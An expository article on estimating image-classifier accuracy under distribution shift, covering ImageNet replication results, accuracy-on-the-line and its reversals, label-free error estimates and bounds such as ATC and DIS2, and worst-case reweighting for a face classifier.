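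This result has replaced the 2019 interpretation that the drop was mainly a failure to cope with a faithful copy of the test set. The classifiers are still sensitive to difficulty, since a 4.5-point difference in how often people picked the pictures accompanied a difference of about 8 points in accuracy. The correction also weakens the evidence about test-set reuse. The slope between old and new accuracy falls to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the data no longer exclude a slope slightly below 1, which growing reuse would produce.

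The same bias can arise whenever testers match cases on a noisy measurement. If they match patients at two hospitals on a single blood pressure reading, the patients from the hospital with the lower average pressure will tend to have lower true pressures than the patients they are matched with.

### Matching on the model's confidence

In *Re-assessing accuracy degradation*, Anzaku, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired each new picture with an old one without using human judgements. The model had to predict the same label for both pictures, with confidences within 0.01 of each other. Confidence here is the highest probability the model gives to any label. Across 286 ImageNet models, the accuracy gap between the paired pictures was on average 64 percent smaller than the gap between the full test sets. For 278 models on three alternatives to the CIFAR-10 test set, the reduction was 51 to 61 percent.

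One large model, BEiT, was 88.6 percent accurate on the old pictures and 80.6 percent accurate on the new ones. Among the paired pictures, it was 90.3 percent accurate on the old ones and 87.7 percent accurate on the new ones. It was only 56.6 percent accurate on the unpaired new pictures, which implies that these made up about 23 percent of the new set.

Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the models remain robust and that harmless differences between the test sets probably cause the drop. Their evidence supports a narrower claim. Selection frequency comes from people, whereas confidence comes from the model under test, so matching on it removes many of the pictures that the model finds difficult, including any that it finds difficult because of a real weakness. The small gap between paired pictures shows that the model's confidence remained a fairly good guide to its accuracy. This is useful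 if the system can pass uncertain cases to a person. Without such a fallback, the error on the new pictures is still 19.4 percent. (In a talk that year, Anzaku, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of DNNs on Replicated Datasets*, raised another possible cause, the assumption that each picture has only one correct label.)

### Accuracy on the line

The close relation between old and new accuracy turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested thousands of models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on several pairs of source and target data. When they plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, the points for many pairs lay close to a line, though not the line on which the two accuracies are equal. Older theory had only set bounds on the gap between the two accuracies and did not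 predict such a regular pattern.

The line is straightest when each accuracy a is replaced by its probit, Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard normal curve with a share a of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0 and one of 84 percent becomes about 1. The fitted equation is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + v.

This line explained 99.6 percent of the variation in transformed target accuracy for 219 models on the two ImageNet test sets, and 98.4 percent for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

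Recht and colleagues had shown how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The probit of this accuracy is linear in s for each test set, so the probits for two test sets are linear functions of each other. This relationship holds only if the same pictures are difficult for all models.

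Two models are enough for a rough prediction. A line through the 2019 results for AlexNet and the best model has u = 0.94 and v = −0.305. It gives these predictions for four other models.

| Model | Old accuracy, percent | Predicted new accuracy, percent | Measured new accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 62.0 | 61.9 |
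| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The earlier formula in percentage points predicts 18.8 percent for the last model, which shows why the transformation matters. If a new test set is harder by the same amount for every model, the slope is 1 on the probit scale but above 1 in percentage points at these accuracies. The slope of 1.11 is therefore weaker evidence against test-set reuse than it first appears.

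The line predicts a new model's error in a target where other models' errors are already known. It cannot predict how a model will do at a new hospital until someone labels data from that hospital, although some later methods use agreement between models in place of labels.

### When better models do worse

In 2021 there were already exceptions to the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data. Adding random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images reduced the share of variation the line explained to 44 percent. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95 percent accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50 to 95 percent at a new hospital. Models pretrained on other data sometimes followed a different line.

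The relation between source and target accuracy can also reverse. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Grass is a spurious cue because it goes with the right answer in the source but not reliably in the target. If the target contains cows on sand and camels on grass, a model that relies more on the background is more accurate in the source and less accurate in the target.

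Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. For Camelyon17, they took ten networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The differences were small, so the team also trained versions with an extra penalty that pushed them to rely on different features, which made the reversal obvious. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together using only the versions with ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals because those studies sampled too narrow a range of models. When a reversal occurs, a developer who chooses the version with the best source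 accuracy would reject the ones that work best in the target.

Pooling the target data can hide a reversal too. Consider two models and a target that consists of two groups of patients.

| | Source accuracy, percent | Target, 77 percent of patients | Target, other 23 percent | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 50 | 73.1 |
| Model B | 90 | 78 | 80 | 78.5 |

Model B is better in the source and in the target as a whole, but worse for most of the target's patients.

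In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in standard test data. They recorded which models classified each target image correctly, then used an algorithm to search for a subset of a given size with the lowest possible correlation between source and target accuracy. The algorithm gave every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights step by step, with a penalty if they did not add up to the chosen size.

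The most striking result came from chest X-rays, where the models had to detect any abnormality. The developers trained up to 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 target images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The largest subsets with a clear reversal made up about half of the target data for online comments, a quarter to 40 percent for the tissue images, and only 6 percent for sketches.

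A search like this will always find the most unfavourable subset, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models that had played no part in the search. The reversal on the X-rays was weaker but still present when those models also had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the most frequently misclassified images, so difficult or mislabelled images alone do not explain the reversal.

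The correlation does not measure how much accuracy is lost. It can be strongly negative even when the difference is small, as in the example above, where model B is only two points worse for the larger group. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at the second, which gives their rank but not the size of the loss. The controls used new models but not new patients, so a hospital has no rule for deciding whether its next patient belongs to the subset. Pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were only somewhat more common in the subset (68 percent) than overall (61 percent).

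Vision-language models with no specific training for these tasks kept a correlation of at least 0.62 on the subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, because both source and target may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy may be common partly because of which test sets researchers have built. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that test sets with a clear line lack the harmful changes in spurious cues they are supposed to test. The 2021 finding therefore no longer supports a general rule that improving source accuracy improves target accuracy. It is still useful for predicting a new model's accuracy on a target where someone has checked that the line holds for similar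 models.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running their search on every new benchmark, but most users can't train hundreds or thousands of models. A team with a few dozen models can instead fit a separate line for each recorded group, such as each diagnosis or type of scanner. Reactor analysts similarly separate their data by power shape before they set a limit. This method will miss any reversal in a group that the records do not identify.

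## Estimating image-classifier error at new sites without labels

Fitting a separate line for each group of patients requires labelled data from the new hospital, which often has none. A pathology department that installs a tumour detector may have thousands of digital tissue slides but no pathologist free to label them. An ecologist who puts cameras in another forest may collect 100,000 photographs that nobody has sorted by species. In both cases, the developers have a trained classifier, labelled images from the old sites (the source) and unlabelled images from the new site (the target).

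### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known bound for this situation, for classifiers with two possible answers. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training algorithm could have produced, such as all linear rules on a given set of image features. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

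The source error is measured on the labelled images. The divergence d compares the two sets of images without using labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the source images and some fraction of the target images, and ½d is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs in H. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. A small λ means that one classifier in H works well at both sites.

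Let g be the classifier that reaches λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target image, either g is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most g's target error plus their disagreement rate on the target. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source, which is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The bound is usually too loose to use, because ½d accounts for every pair of classifiers in H, including implausible ones. Suppose the old hospital's stain turns tissue pink and the new hospital's stain turns it purple. If H contains two classifiers that agree on all pink slides and disagree on all purple ones, ½d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100 percent, even if the tumour detector works equally well on both colours.

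Estimating d from a limited number of images adds to the problem. With m unlabelled images from each site, the theorem adds a sampling term,

4√( (2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where D measures the flexibility of H and is close to the number of adjustable weights for linear rules. With 1,000 weights and 100,000 images per site, this term alone is almost 2, or 200 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 250 million images per site.

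More unlabeled images don't help estimate λ, because it includes a target error and so depends on target labels. Users of the bound normally assume that λ is small.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 unlabelled tissue patches from a new hospital and gets 20 wrong, an error of 2 percent. If every correct label were reversed, the same predictions would have an error of 98 percent. The images, predictions and confidence scores are identical in both cases, so any method that uses no target labels must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 50 percent would be off by 48 points in each case, and any other estimate would be off by more in one of them.

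Some labels could realistically reverse, though nobody expects all of them to. Suppose 200 of the patches show dark, dense tissue that hardly occurred at the old hospitals, and the detector calls all of it tumour. The error is 2 percent if the tissue is tumour and 22 percent if it is harmless inflammation, so an upper bound that holds in both cases has to be at least 22 percent.

Assuming covariate shift does not settle the question, because it implies only that identical patches have identical labels at the old and new hospitals, and the old hospitals had almost no patches like these. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme case. In it, 1,000 source points alternate with 1,000 target points along a line, and every source point is labelled 0 and every target point 1. No point belongs to both sets, so covariate shift holds trivially.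 If H consists of rules that split the line at one place, ½d is only 0.001, because any interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. Yet the rule "always 0" is always right on the source and always wrong on the target. The classical bound still holds here, but only because λ is 0.999.

They also prove that, without target labels, neither covariate shift with a small divergence nor covariate shift with a small λ is enough to guarantee learning a good classifier for the target.

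### Estimates from the model's confidence

Practical methods assume that some pattern in the model's output carries over from source to target. The simplest method, average confidence (AC), estimates the error as one minus the model's mean confidence on the target images. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on those images, meaning, for example, that it correctly classifies 90 percent of the images to which it assigns 90 percent confidence. Developers can calibrate a model on source data, but the calibration often fails on new data. A variant called difference of confidences (DoC) adds the drop in mean confidence from source to target to the measured source error.

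Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts images instead of averaging. The developer chooses a threshold so that the share of source images below it equals the source error rate. The estimated target error is the share of target images below the same threshold. Suppose the model has these confidences on ten source and ten target images:

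| Images | Confidence, percent |
|---|---|
| Source | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 |
| Target | 99, 96, 94, 91, 88, 82, 74, 71, 65, 58 |

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets the threshold so that the number of source images below it equals the number the model got wrong. If the model got two wrong, a threshold of 75 percent works, regardless of which two they were. Four of the ten target images fall below 75 percent, so ATC estimates an error of 40 percent. From the same numbers, average confidence (AC) estimates 18 percent and difference of confidences (DoC) estimates 25 percent.

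Garg and colleagues found that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on shifts that included corrupted images, replicated test sets and new subgroups. However, ATC is still accurate only if the share of low-confidence images at the new site matches the share of misclassified images. If the detector is 99 percent confident about the 200 dark patches, ATC counts none of them as errors, even if the detector is wrong about them.

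### Estimates from class proportions

The mix of predicted labels can reveal errors that confidence does not. Suppose half of the source patches contained tumour. At the new hospital, the detector labels nine of every ten patches healthy and one tumour, each with 95 percent confidence. Average confidence (AC) therefore gives an estimated error of 5 percent. But if half of the new patches also contain tumour, at least four of every ten labels must be wrong.

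Optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the smallest total penalty, turns this observation into an estimate. The analyst assigns a label to every target image so that the total penalty is as small as possible, keeping the labels in the same proportions as in the source. The penalty for assigning label y to an image is one minus the model's probability for y, and the average penalty is the estimated error. In the example, four patches that the detector calls healthy have to take the tumour label, with a penalty of 0.95 each, and the other six have a penalty of 0.05 each, so the estimate is 41 percent.

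Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, prove that AC is the transport calculation with each image given the label the model chose. No other assignment gives a lower result, so the transport estimate of error is never below AC's. They tested both methods on sea radar, where waves change the background from hour to hour. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and estimated each detector's error on 70 other recordings. Their accuracy measure gives equal weight to recordings with low and high error rates. For telling targets from background, AC missed the true error by 32 points on average, ATC by 27, the transport estimate by 4 and a version of it with a threshold by 2. With five classes, the figures were 38, 32, 10 and 6 points.

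Their comparison leaves out Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), a 2023 method for image classifiers that does almost the same calculation, so it is stronger evidence for using transport than for using their version of it. The method also assumes that the class proportions have hardly changed. That suits a radar that watches the same buoys for three days, but class proportions differ more between hospitals. If only one patch in ten at the new hospital contains tumour, the detector in the example could make no errors and still have an estimated error of 41 percent.

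The same weakness affects other scores that use the spread of predictions over classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 label-free scores and found the most robust was the nuclear norm, which summarises the table of predicted probabilities for all images. With ten classes, the norm is 1 if the model is certain about every image and uses all classes equally, and 0.32 if the model is certain but always predicts the same class. The norm became less reliable when some classes were much more common than others. A good classifier could therefore get a low score on images from a forest camera that mostly photographs empty undergrowth, wrongly suggesting that it is failing.

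### Agreement between models

Two models that disagree about an image cannot both be right, and counting disagreements requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on source and target data tend to fall on a line on the probit scale, with about the same slope and intercept as the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

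Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90 percent of source images and 80 percent of target images, and another pair agrees on 95 and 88 percent. After a probit transform of these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.33. A network with 92 percent accuracy on the source should have about 83 percent on the target.

With more pairs, the developer can also check the method without labels by seeing whether the agreement rates form a line. If they don't, the estimate deserves little trust. The check is incomplete because, as Zang and colleagues point out, networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes after a shift, and such mistakes never appear as disagreement.

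One remedy is to compare the classifier with a separately trained model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a general model trained on a large and varied collection of captioned images, which can score how well an image fits the name of each class. The paper's method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's scores so that its probabilities are as close as possible to the classifier's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. FRAP scores each image by how closely the classifier's probabilities match this average, then uses a threshold set on source data to convert the scores into an estimated error rate, as in ATC.

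Over 18 test settings, FRAP's estimates missed the true error by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for a thresholded version of COT, 8.5 for ATC, 12.3 for AC and 14.9 for counting disagreements between two networks. But FRAP was less accurate than a version of ATC on satellite images, where they missed by 3.4 and 2.3 points, and much less accurate than AC on handwritten digits, where they missed by 12.4 and 2.0. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random numbers, FRAP's average miss rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. Most of FRAP's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on CLIP recognising the images. Their tests included no tissue slides, and they acknowledge that the method is limited by how accurate the outside model is on the new images.

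### A bound from a trained critic

A hospital deciding whether to switch a detector on may care less about the most accurate estimate than about a figure that the error will not exceed. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, proposed such a bound, called DIS2. For two classifiers h and g, let ε_S(h, g) and ε_T(h, g) be the shares of source and target images on which they disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is

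Δ(h, g) = ε_T(h, g) − ε_S(h, g).

Let y* be the rule that always gives the correct label. Disagreeing with y* is the same as making an error, so

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*).

This identity holds by definition, but without target labels nobody can calculate its last term. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic g, a second classifier that they train to agree with h on source images and to disagree with h on target images. The bound requires that

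Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, g).

In other words, if the critic's answers were the correct labels, the model's error would rise from source to target by at least as much as it really does. Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, g) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target images. The square root is the finite-sample term, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the source error is 5 percent and the critic disagrees with the model on 3 percent of source images and 18 percent of target images. With 5,000 held-out images from each site and δ = 0.01, the bound is 5 + 15 + 4.8, or about 25 percent.

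An unrestricted critic would distinguish the new hospital's slides and disagree on every one, making the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear rules, based either on features from the network's last layers or on its logits, the raw scores for each class. They cite evidence that linear rules on such features can come close to the correct labels even after a large shift.

In the dark-tissue example, a linear critic might agree with the detector everywhere except on the 200 dark patches. With a source error of 2 percent, the bound would be 22 percent plus the finite-sample term. This bound would hold if the dark tissue is harmless, but not if every label were reversed. The condition rules out that second case unless a linear rule can reverse all the detector's answers on the target and still agree with it on the source.

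A badly trained critic makes the bound too low, because it finds less disagreement than is possible. On source images, Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic with an ordinary classification loss, using the model's answers as the labels. On target images, they minimise

ln( 1 + exp(score for the model's answer − average score for the other classes) ),

which pushes the critic away from the model's answer. An older loss function for the same purpose found an average discrepancy of only 17 points on held-out data, while theirs found 33.

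Some training methods make the condition less likely to hold. Domain-adversarial training penalises a network for computing features that distinguish source from target. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be converted into a classifier that identifies the site correctly (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, so the penalty also limits the discrepancy any critic can find. The true error may rise by more than this limit.

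### How often the estimates were too low

Rosenfeld and Garg compared the methods on 11 image datasets. One of these, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from three source hospitals and two target hospitals. The table gives results for networks trained without the domain-adversarial penalty.

| Method | Cases with error underestimated, percent | Average shortfall in those cases, points | Average distance from true error, points |
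|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 90 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| DoC | 83 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| ATC | 71 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| COT | 74 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| DIS2, critic on logits | 1 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| DIS2, critic on features | 0 | none | 28.1 |
| DIS2 on logits, no finite-sample term | 24 | 7.7 | 8.9 |

An unbiased estimate would be too low about half of the time, so the first column is partly unfair to methods that don't claim to give a bound. Still, all four of these methods tended to underestimate the error, and their estimates became less accurate as the true error grew. DIS2 was almost never too low, but it was typically about 15 percentage points too high. For a detector with a true error of 10 percent, its estimate would be about 25 percent. With domain-adversarial networks, the version of DIS2 that uses logits was too low in 25 percent of cases, while the version that uses features was still never too low.

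Adding a fixed safety margin to ATC's error estimates works nearly as well as using DIS2. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a margin that made the estimates at least as high as the true error in 95 percent of cases on ten datasets, then tested it on an eleventh, holding out each dataset in turn. The adjusted estimates were high enough in 94 percent of the test cases and were, on average, as close to the true error as DIS2's. But when they were too low, they missed by almost 9 points, compared with 0.1 for DIS2.

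They describe their bound as valid "effectively 100% of the time", which is true in these tests. But the many test cases come from only 11 datasets, four of which are subsets of ImageNet. Even if all 11 were independent and the condition held on every one, it could still fail on up to 24 percent of new datasets, at 95 percent confidence.

Anyone with target labels can test afterwards whether the condition held. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, Rosenfeld and Garg could show with near certainty that it held in 56 percent of cases using features and 26 percent using logits. In the remaining cases, the data were inconclusive. A hospital with that many labels does not need the test, because it can measure the error directly.

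### Newer bounds

Two recent theories improve other parts of the classical bound. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, defines the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h as the largest value, over all rules f in H, of

(share of target images on which h and f disagree) − (source error of f).

This quantity involves no target labels. If f is the rule that reaches λ, then h's target error is at most its disagreement with f plus f's own target error. The disagreement is at most the multiaccuracy error plus f's source error, so

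target error of h ≤ multiaccuracy error + λ.

The older approach also adds the source error of the trained classifier. Suppose the two sites are identical and the best rule in H has an error of 5 percent at each, so that λ is 10 percent. The older bound is then 15 percent for the best classifier, while the new one can fall to 10 percent for a classifier trained to have almost no multiaccuracy error. The new bound still includes λ, which Stavropoulos confirms is unavoidable in the worst case.

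*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) defines concept shift in a way that works even when two sites have no images in common. Older theories compare an image's label at one site with the label the same image would have at the other, which is meaningless if one hospital's slides are all pink and the other's are all purple. Chen and Xia instead match the two sets of images using a form of optimal transport with an added entropy term, which always gives a unique matching. They define concept shift as the average difference in labels between matched images, which are mostly similar. Their bound is the source error plus two terms, the concept shift and the distance between matched images, scaled by how sharply the model's output and the loss can change. Developers can estimate every part of the bound, but estimating concept shift requires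 labelled images from both sites, so the bound is more useful for explaining an error than for predicting one.

### What a few target labels add

A pathologist could probably settle whether the 200 dark patches are tumour or inflammation by labelling ten of them. More generally, labelling a random sample of target images makes it possible to estimate the error without assuming anything about the shift. If a detector gets 30 of 300 randomly chosen patches wrong, the exact binomial method gives an upper 95 percent limit of about 13 percent on its error rate. The 300 patches should come from different patients.

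The unlabelled images can then make the estimate more precise. In prediction-powered inference, the analyst guesses the probability of an error on every image, for example as one minus the model's confidence, and calculates

average guess on the unlabelled images + average of (actual error − guess) on the labelled ones.

The second average corrects any bias in the guesses, as long as the labelled images are a random sample of the target, so bad guesses make the estimate less precise but not too optimistic. If the true error is 10 percent, 300 labels alone give a standard error of 1.7 points. Adding 20,000 unlabelled images, with guesses that explain half of the variation in errors, reduces it to 1.2 points, about the same as doubling the number of labels.

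If staff label only the most puzzling slides, they violate the assumption of random sampling. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers the case where labelled and unlabelled inputs differ by a covariate shift. The analyst then has to decide whether to estimate the error over all the images or only the unlabelled ones, because the two errors can differ.

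Guarantees for each class require more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that return a list of possible labels, which should contain the right one with a stated probability for every class. Determining how often the lists contain the right label at a new site takes a labelled sample from that site, because source labels and unlabelled target images are not enough without assumptions about the shift. The number of labels needed for each class is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the desired precision, so halving ε takes four times as many. Examples of rare classes also have to be found before they can be labelled. If a species appears in one photograph out of 1,000, an ecologist has to sort through about 50,000 photographs to find 50 that show it.

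## Worst-case changes in conditions for a face-image classifier

Before a product goes on sale, its developers may have no images from the new site, so they can't use unlabelled images to estimate the error there. They can still use their own labelled test data to calculate the error under each change in conditions they consider plausible, and report the highest.

### Reweighting the test set

Suppose a team tests a face-image classifier on 900 daytime images, with an error of 2 percent, and on 100 night images, with an error of 12 percent. The pooled error is 3 percent. A customer expects half of its images to come from the night. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each test image by

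w = share of such images in the target / their share in the test set,

which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for a daytime image and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night image. The 18 daytime mistakes and 12 night mistakes then give an estimated target error of

(18 × 0.556 + 12 × 5) / 1,000 = 7 percent.

Most of this estimate comes from 100 images. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

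If the loss varied equally by day and by night, the weighted average would be about as precise as an unweighted average of 360 images. But the loss varies more at night, so the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, slightly above the 1.3 points expected from 360 images.

Suppose the customer knows only that night images will make up at most 80 percent of use. If their share is s, the error is 2 + 10s percent. The error rises with s, so the worst case is 10 percent, at s = 0.8. At that share, the effective sample size is about 155 and the standard error is 2.6 points, so an upper 95 percent limit on the worst case is about 14 percent.

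### Inputs that the test set lacks

If a tenth of the customer's images show faces in fog and the test set contains no fog, the weight for fog is 0.1 divided by zero. The formula still produces an estimate, because it only adds up losses on images in the test set. If the other 90 percent of the customer's images are split equally between day and night, the true error could be anywhere from 6.3 percent (no mistakes in fog) to 16.3 percent (only mistakes in fog). The only warning sign is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and analysts remove this sign if they rescale the weights to average 1.

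Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) note, for example, in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where there are events that never occur in an emergency department.

If the customer's cameras perform worse in the dark than the cameras that took the test images, the 12 percent figure is also wrong, and no value of s corrects it.

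### Splitting a rise in error by its cause

Once some labelled target images exist, reweighting can help explain a rise in error. Suppose the customer measures an error of 9 percent on a set of images, half of which were taken at night. This is 6 points above the pooled error of 3 percent. Reweighting shows that 4 of those points come from the new mix of day and night images, and the other 2 come from changes within the day or night images.

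Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend this calculation to sites whose inputs only partly overlap. They define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both source and target:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the source and target densities. Let R_p(x) and R_q(x) be the model's expected loss at x in the source and the target. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

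- the average of R_p over the shared distribution minus its average over the source, which is large if the target has more of the familiar but difficult inputs
- the average of R_q − R_p over the shared distribution, which measures concept shift
- the average of R_q over the target minus its average over the shared distribution, which is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

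The analyst finds the weights by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. When there are equal numbers of both, each source input gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from the target, and each target input gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from the source.

The three parts suggest different remedies. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70 percent there and 61 percent in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to concept shift, so the team looked for a missing variable. A new model that included education reached 70 percent in Maryland. The example shows that the method can help find a cause the team already knew, but real causes may be harder to guess. *Who experiences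 large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the analysis by searching for subgroups in which either kind of shift does serious harm. An expert sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest rise in loss that matter before the search.

Without target labels, such a split needs an assumption. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features, given those few and the label, stays the same. Their method looks for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and make the reweighted source inputs match the target inputs. This can work only if the remaining features differ enough from one label to another.

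In one test, they raised the share of positive COVID-19 cases from 40 to 80 percent among older people and from 40 to 50 percent among younger people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for a method that assumes label shift and 1.6 for one that assumes covariate shift. The simulation satisfied their method's assumption exactly. The improvement was much smaller on real differences between US states and between years, where the better of their two versions had typical errors of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the older methods.

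### Writing a change in conditions as a parameter

Night share is a single number, so finding its worst value is easy. Faces vary in many ways at once, such as age, glasses, beards and make-up, and the proportions depend on one another. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe each change by a parameter δ that shifts the log-odds of an attribute. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the changed condition has

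new log-odds = old log-odds + δ.

In the test set above, the log-odds of a night image are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. Setting δ = 2.2 makes night images half of the total, and δ = 3.6 makes them 80 percent. The parameter can also change a conditional probability, such as the probability of baldness among older men, while everything else about the population stays fixed. A robustness set is the set of all distributions that the permitted values of δ produce.

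For any one δ, the tester could estimate the error by reweighting. But large changes produce large weights, and a search over many values of δ tends to settle where the estimate is high by chance. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the error near δ = 0 by a quadratic:

error(δ) ≈ error(0) + gδ + ½Hδ².

For a yes-or-no attribute W that is 1 with probability p, the slope and curvature are

g = cov(loss, W) and H = cov(loss, (W − p)²).

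If the attribute's probability depends on other variables, the tester calculates these covariances within each combination of those variables' values and averages the results. Both g and H come from the unweighted original test data. For the night images, g is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9 points and H is 0.9 × (0.81 − 0.01) = 0.72 points. The table compares the quadratic approximation with the exact formula.

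| δ | Night images, percent | Error, percent | Quadratic approximation, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2.2 | 50 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 3.6 | 80 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 6.0 | 98 | 11.8 | 21.4 |

The quadratic approximation is good for moderate changes but fails for extreme ones, because it keeps rising while the true error can never exceed the 12 percent error at night. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error for a change in one variable. The bound is proportional to δ² and to how much the curvature changes between 0 and δ. It involves covariances under the changed conditions, so nobody can compute it directly from the test data.

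### Finding the worst change

With many attributes, δ and g become vectors and H a matrix. The tester limits the length of δ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared components, to some value λ, and looks for the δ within that limit that maximises

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

This function can have several peaks, which would normally make the search slow and unreliable. A quadratic with a single limit on length is an exception, known as the trust-region problem, and standard algorithms solve it efficiently. When the worst change lies at the limit, it satisfies

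(μI − H)δ = g

for some number μ that is at least zero and at least as large as H's largest eigenvalue. In most cases the algorithm only has to adjust μ until δ has length λ.

### The experiment on faces

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from a face. They do not endorse this task, but researchers often use it to study bias. Checking a predicted worst case requires images from the changed population, so they used an image generator trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labelled attributes. They could set how common each attribute was, generate faces to match and measure the classifier's true accuracy. The change had 31 parameters and a maximum length of λ = 2.

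They repeated the search on 100 test sets. The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2 percent.

| Search method | Predicted accuracy under the change it found, percent | True accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Reweighting | 82.1 | 88.9 |

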